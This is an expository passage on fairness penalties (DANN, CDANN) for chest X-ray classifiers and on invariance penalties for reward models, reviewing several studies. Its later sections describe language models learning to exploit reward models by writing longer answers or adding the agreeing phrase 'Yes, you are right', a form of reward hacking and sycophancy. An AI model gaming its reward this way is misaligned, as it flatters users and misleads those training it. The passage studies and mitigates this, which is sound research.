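Besides preparing models for new domains, developers use DANN and CDANN to keep a model from relying on an attribute, such as a patient's age or race. The attribute replaces the domain E, and the penalties stay the same. A developer may want the model not only to be accurate but also to make errors equally often in each group.

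### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Fairness criteria usually concern the prediction Ŷ. Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | E=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | E=1)

Equalized odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ=1 | E=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | E=1, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1

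Both groups then have the same false alarm rate and the same missed case rate. Applied to Ŷ, independence is called demographic parity and separation is called equalized odds. If Z satisfies independence, every prediction computed from Z satisfies demographic parity, and if Z satisfies separation, every such prediction satisfies equalized odds. The reverse can fail, because Z may contain information about the group that the classifier does not use.

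The two criteria differ most when a disease is more common in one group. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, an enlarged heart appears in 6.8% of images of patients aged 18 to 40 and 22.9% of images of patients aged 80 to 100 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*). Given 1,000 images from each group, a perfect classifier would flag 68 from the younger group and 229 from the older group.

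Demographic parity requires the same number of flags in both groups, which rules out this classifier. With 68 flags in each group, a classifier misses at least 161 of the 229 older patients with an enlarged heart. With 229 in each, it wrongly flags at least 161 younger patients. Any number in between splits the 161 errors between the groups, so at least one group has an error rate of 8% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the general rule that in at least one group, the error rate is half the difference in prevalence or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error, similar to the one for digits with different class frequencies.

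Equalized odds allows the perfect classifier, which misses nobody and raises no false alarms in either group.

When an imperfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, its flags can still mean different things in different groups. Suppose a sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of patients with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, at every age. A classifier that flags everyone with the sign satisfies equalized odds, but by Bayes' rule, a flagged younger patient has a 23% chance of an enlarged heart and a flagged older patient has a 54% chance. A model that also estimates age can give both patients the right probability. If it flags everyone whose estimated probability is above 30%, it misses 20% of the older patients with an enlarged heart and all of the younger ones.

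So a model whose probabilities are correct can still miss far more cases in one group than in another. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that, when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect deterministic classifier cannot have both equal error rates and flags that are equally likely to be correct in each group.

### Age, race and sex in chest X-rays

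Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six collections of chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the journal version of the same study. The last two columns give the percentage of images with an enlarged heart and with a collapsed lung.

| Collection | Location | Images | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 14.9 | 3.4 |
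| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 22.6 | 0.7 |

The networks learned to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, or "no finding", meaning the image shows no disease. The attributes were age, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race.

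Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, CDANN and three other methods. Two of the three emphasized some groups over others, one by resampling the data and the other (GroupDRO) by concentrating on groups with a high loss. The third averaged the network's weights during training. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston data, using 12 settings and three random seeds for each combination of task, attribute and method.

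To measure how well the features reveal an attribute, the researchers froze each encoder and fitted a logistic regression to predict the attribute from Z. They plot the AUCs and report that ordinarily trained networks' features encode all four attributes to a high degree. The same was true of networks trained on skin and eye images.

Their main measure of unfairness is the gap between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. For the three diseases, that error is missing the disease in a patient who has it, and for "no finding" it is calling a sick patient healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

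Networks whose features encoded more information about the attribute also tended to have larger gaps. The correlations Yang and colleagues highlight range from 0.59 (collapsed lung and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age).

### Fairness at the training hospital

Ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the two age groups for enlarged hearts. DANN and GroupDRO could close it with a similar overall AUC. Resampling reduced gaps in some cases. In another experiment, with networks that detect 14 findings at once, ordinary training gave the best AUC but left large gaps, while DANN and CDANN produced fair models with a small loss in AUC.

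The example above suggests why DANN can lose little accuracy, even though strict independence conflicts with accuracy when prevalence differs. With equally many patients from the two age groups, the sign lowers the classification loss by 0.15 bits and provides only 0.008 bits of information about age group. Age itself would lower the loss by a further 0.03 bits but provides a full bit of information about the group. At a penalty weight of 1, DANN therefore discards age and keeps the sign, and the resulting classifier satisfies equalized odds. DANN would discard the sign as well only at a weight above about 18.

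The comparison also makes all the methods look somewhat better, because it is based on the best trade-off among many settings. A penalty weight that ruined the AUC does not count against DANN if another weight worked.

Closing the gaps made the models worse in ways that AUC does not measure. For "no finding", fairer models had a larger difference between groups in calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. This is the conflict expected from the example with the sign. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores for both "no finding" and fluid around the lungs.

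To check whether differences in prevalence explain the gaps, Yang and colleagues built a test set in which every combination of age and race had the same disease rate. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

### Fairness at new hospitals

Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC in the other collections, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues computed the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with sex and race combined. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5. Networks with the best trade-off between fairness and AUC in Boston often did not have the best trade-off at the new hospitals.

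An ordinarily trained network learned to predict "no finding" from the Stanford data. On that data, the share of sick patients it called healthy differed by 0.1 points between women and men, a gap that was not statistically significant. On the Boston data, the share rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

A change in prevalence alone cannot produce such a gap, because it does not change the error rate within each class. So the features of sick women and sick men must have differed in Boston in a way that affected the prediction. Separation at the training hospital does not rule out such a difference.

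A model that is the fairest at the training hospital may not be fair elsewhere, so developers need another way to choose. Yang and colleagues discarded networks whose validation AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinarily trained one, then tried eight rules for choosing among the rest using only data from the training hospital. They tested the chosen networks in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital.

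Yang and colleagues also compared the methods by choosing, for each one, the network with the smallest fairness gap at the hospital that supplied its training data. Of these networks, the one trained with DANN had the smallest average gap at new hospitals. They make no separate claim about CDANN at those hospitals, so the study does not show whether conditioning on the disease helps fairness transfer.

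The evidence for DANN's advantage is weaker than the reported P value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ suggests. A rank-sum test on 42 values per method could not give a P value anywhere near that small, even if DANN did better in every comparison. The test probably used the 1,000 bootstrap resamples from the same analysis, and drawing more resamples lowers the P value without adding hospitals or patients.

### Whether hiding the attribute causes fairness

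The claim that networks use demographic features as "shortcuts" is inferred from the measured gaps, AUCs and correlations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it. A third factor, such as how strongly a network fits its training data, could also increase both the encoding and the gap. DANN provides better evidence than the correlations because it acts on the encoding directly, but it also changes other properties of the features. Yang and colleagues cautiously conclude that removing demographic information "may be the key" to models that stay fair elsewhere.

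They also warn against removing every trace of an attribute. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model should rely on it to the extent of that effect. Race may affect disease through socioeconomic conditions, which vary between places and over time. Making a model worse for everybody can also equalize error rates.

Pretraining at a much larger scale has not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a large model trained on X-rays and text with board-certified radiologists. The model's gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists', and its features encoded more about patients' demographics than radiologists could tell from the images.

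### Reward models and a penalty without a discriminator

A reward model scores a language model's answers. To train one, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model r then learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one, by minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If annotators tend to choose long answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers, and the language model then learns to write long answers.

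Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to prevent this with the approach of Veitch and colleagues. They divide the answers into bins by the attribute, for instance 10, 20 or 30 bins of length, and add a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′), over pairs of bins m and m′

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Veitch and colleagues used, relies on a kernel k, a function that is large when two scores are similar:

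MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are scores drawn independently from one bin, and s and s′ from the other. If the bins have the same distribution, scores are on average as similar across bins as within them, and the distance is zero. With the Gaussian kernel k(r, s) = exp(−(r − s)²/2), if every answer scores 1 in one bin and 0 in the other, the squared distance is 2 − 2e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.79.

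This method doesn't require training a second network, but its estimate is noisy when bins are small. The length experiment spreads 128 pairs of answers over 30 bins, so each bin has fewer than nine answers on average.

Wang and colleagues test two versions. The unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin, so it approximates independence. The conditional version compares chosen answers with chosen ones and rejected answers with rejected ones, so it approximates separation.

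### An added phrase of agreement

The clearest comparison uses an artificial cue, the phrase "Yes, you are right." In each prompt, the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt about it. The researchers added the phrase to the chosen response in 80% of the pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

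| Reward model | All 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7 |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6 |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8 |

The theory predicts this order. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and scores every chosen answer high and every rejected one low. Then 80% of the answers with the phrase get a high score, compared with 20% of those without it. The unconditional penalty penalizes the model for this difference, while the conditional penalty is zero. The rule of Veitch and colleagues also favors the conditional version, because the label influenced the text when the researchers added the phrase based on which answer was chosen.

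The experiment is a more limited test of sycophancy than its name suggests. The user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The penalty removed a verbal habit, but the experiment does not show whether the model would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

### Mixed results on reviews and demographics

A second experiment used reviews in which every positive example was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The language model classified each review as positive or negative. The table shows averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is the percentage correct on reviews that mention the concept. Bias measures how far the concept itself shifts predictions towards positive or negative, ignoring the sign, and zero is best.

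| Reviews | Measure | No penalty | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always gave the lowest bias, but its accuracy on the IMDB film reviews fell to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random has no bias, so the lower bias on IMDB is not clearly an improvement. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work.

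On a test of discrimination by age, gender and race, the unconditional penalty reduced the average effect of these attributes on the model's decisions from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty reduced it only to 0.084. When only a person's name indicated their gender, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Neither penalty was best in every case, and Wang and colleagues do not use their causal diagram to work out when the conditional one is preferable.

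### When a longer answer is better

For length, the researchers trained many language models with different settings and compared each with the model before reinforcement learning. Both versions of the penalty did better than a standard reward model combined with an explicit deduction for length. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, those with a larger λ ranked shorter answers higher.

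But length differs from a meaningless phrase because answers are often longer for a good reason. Suppose long and short answers are equally common, and 70% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones contain a necessary explanation. A reward model that gives 1 to answers with the explanation and 0 to the others doesn't use length, but its average score is still 0.7 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones. The unconditional penalty therefore pushes it to undervalue the explanation or to favor short answers that contain it.

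The conditional penalty avoids this if every pair contrasts an answer that has the explanation with one that lacks it. All chosen answers then score 1 and all rejected ones 0, whatever their length. But in some real pairs both answers lack the explanation and annotators still choose one, so some chosen answers lack it. If long chosen answers contain the explanation more often than short chosen ones, the conditional penalty also penalizes an accurate score.

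Veitch and colleagues describe the same difficulty with product reviews. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful, but a predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the added detail. Wang and colleagues concede that it is very hard to halve the length of a response without changing anything else, and they define "true" causes as those the user believes to be true. The developer therefore decides whether length should count, and the penalty only enforces that decision.

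*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical problems, the researchers grouped answers by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. Their method reduced this variation substantially compared with strong baselines. But if longer solutions are more often correct, an accurate reward model will give them higher scores on average, so small variation alone does not show that the scores are right.
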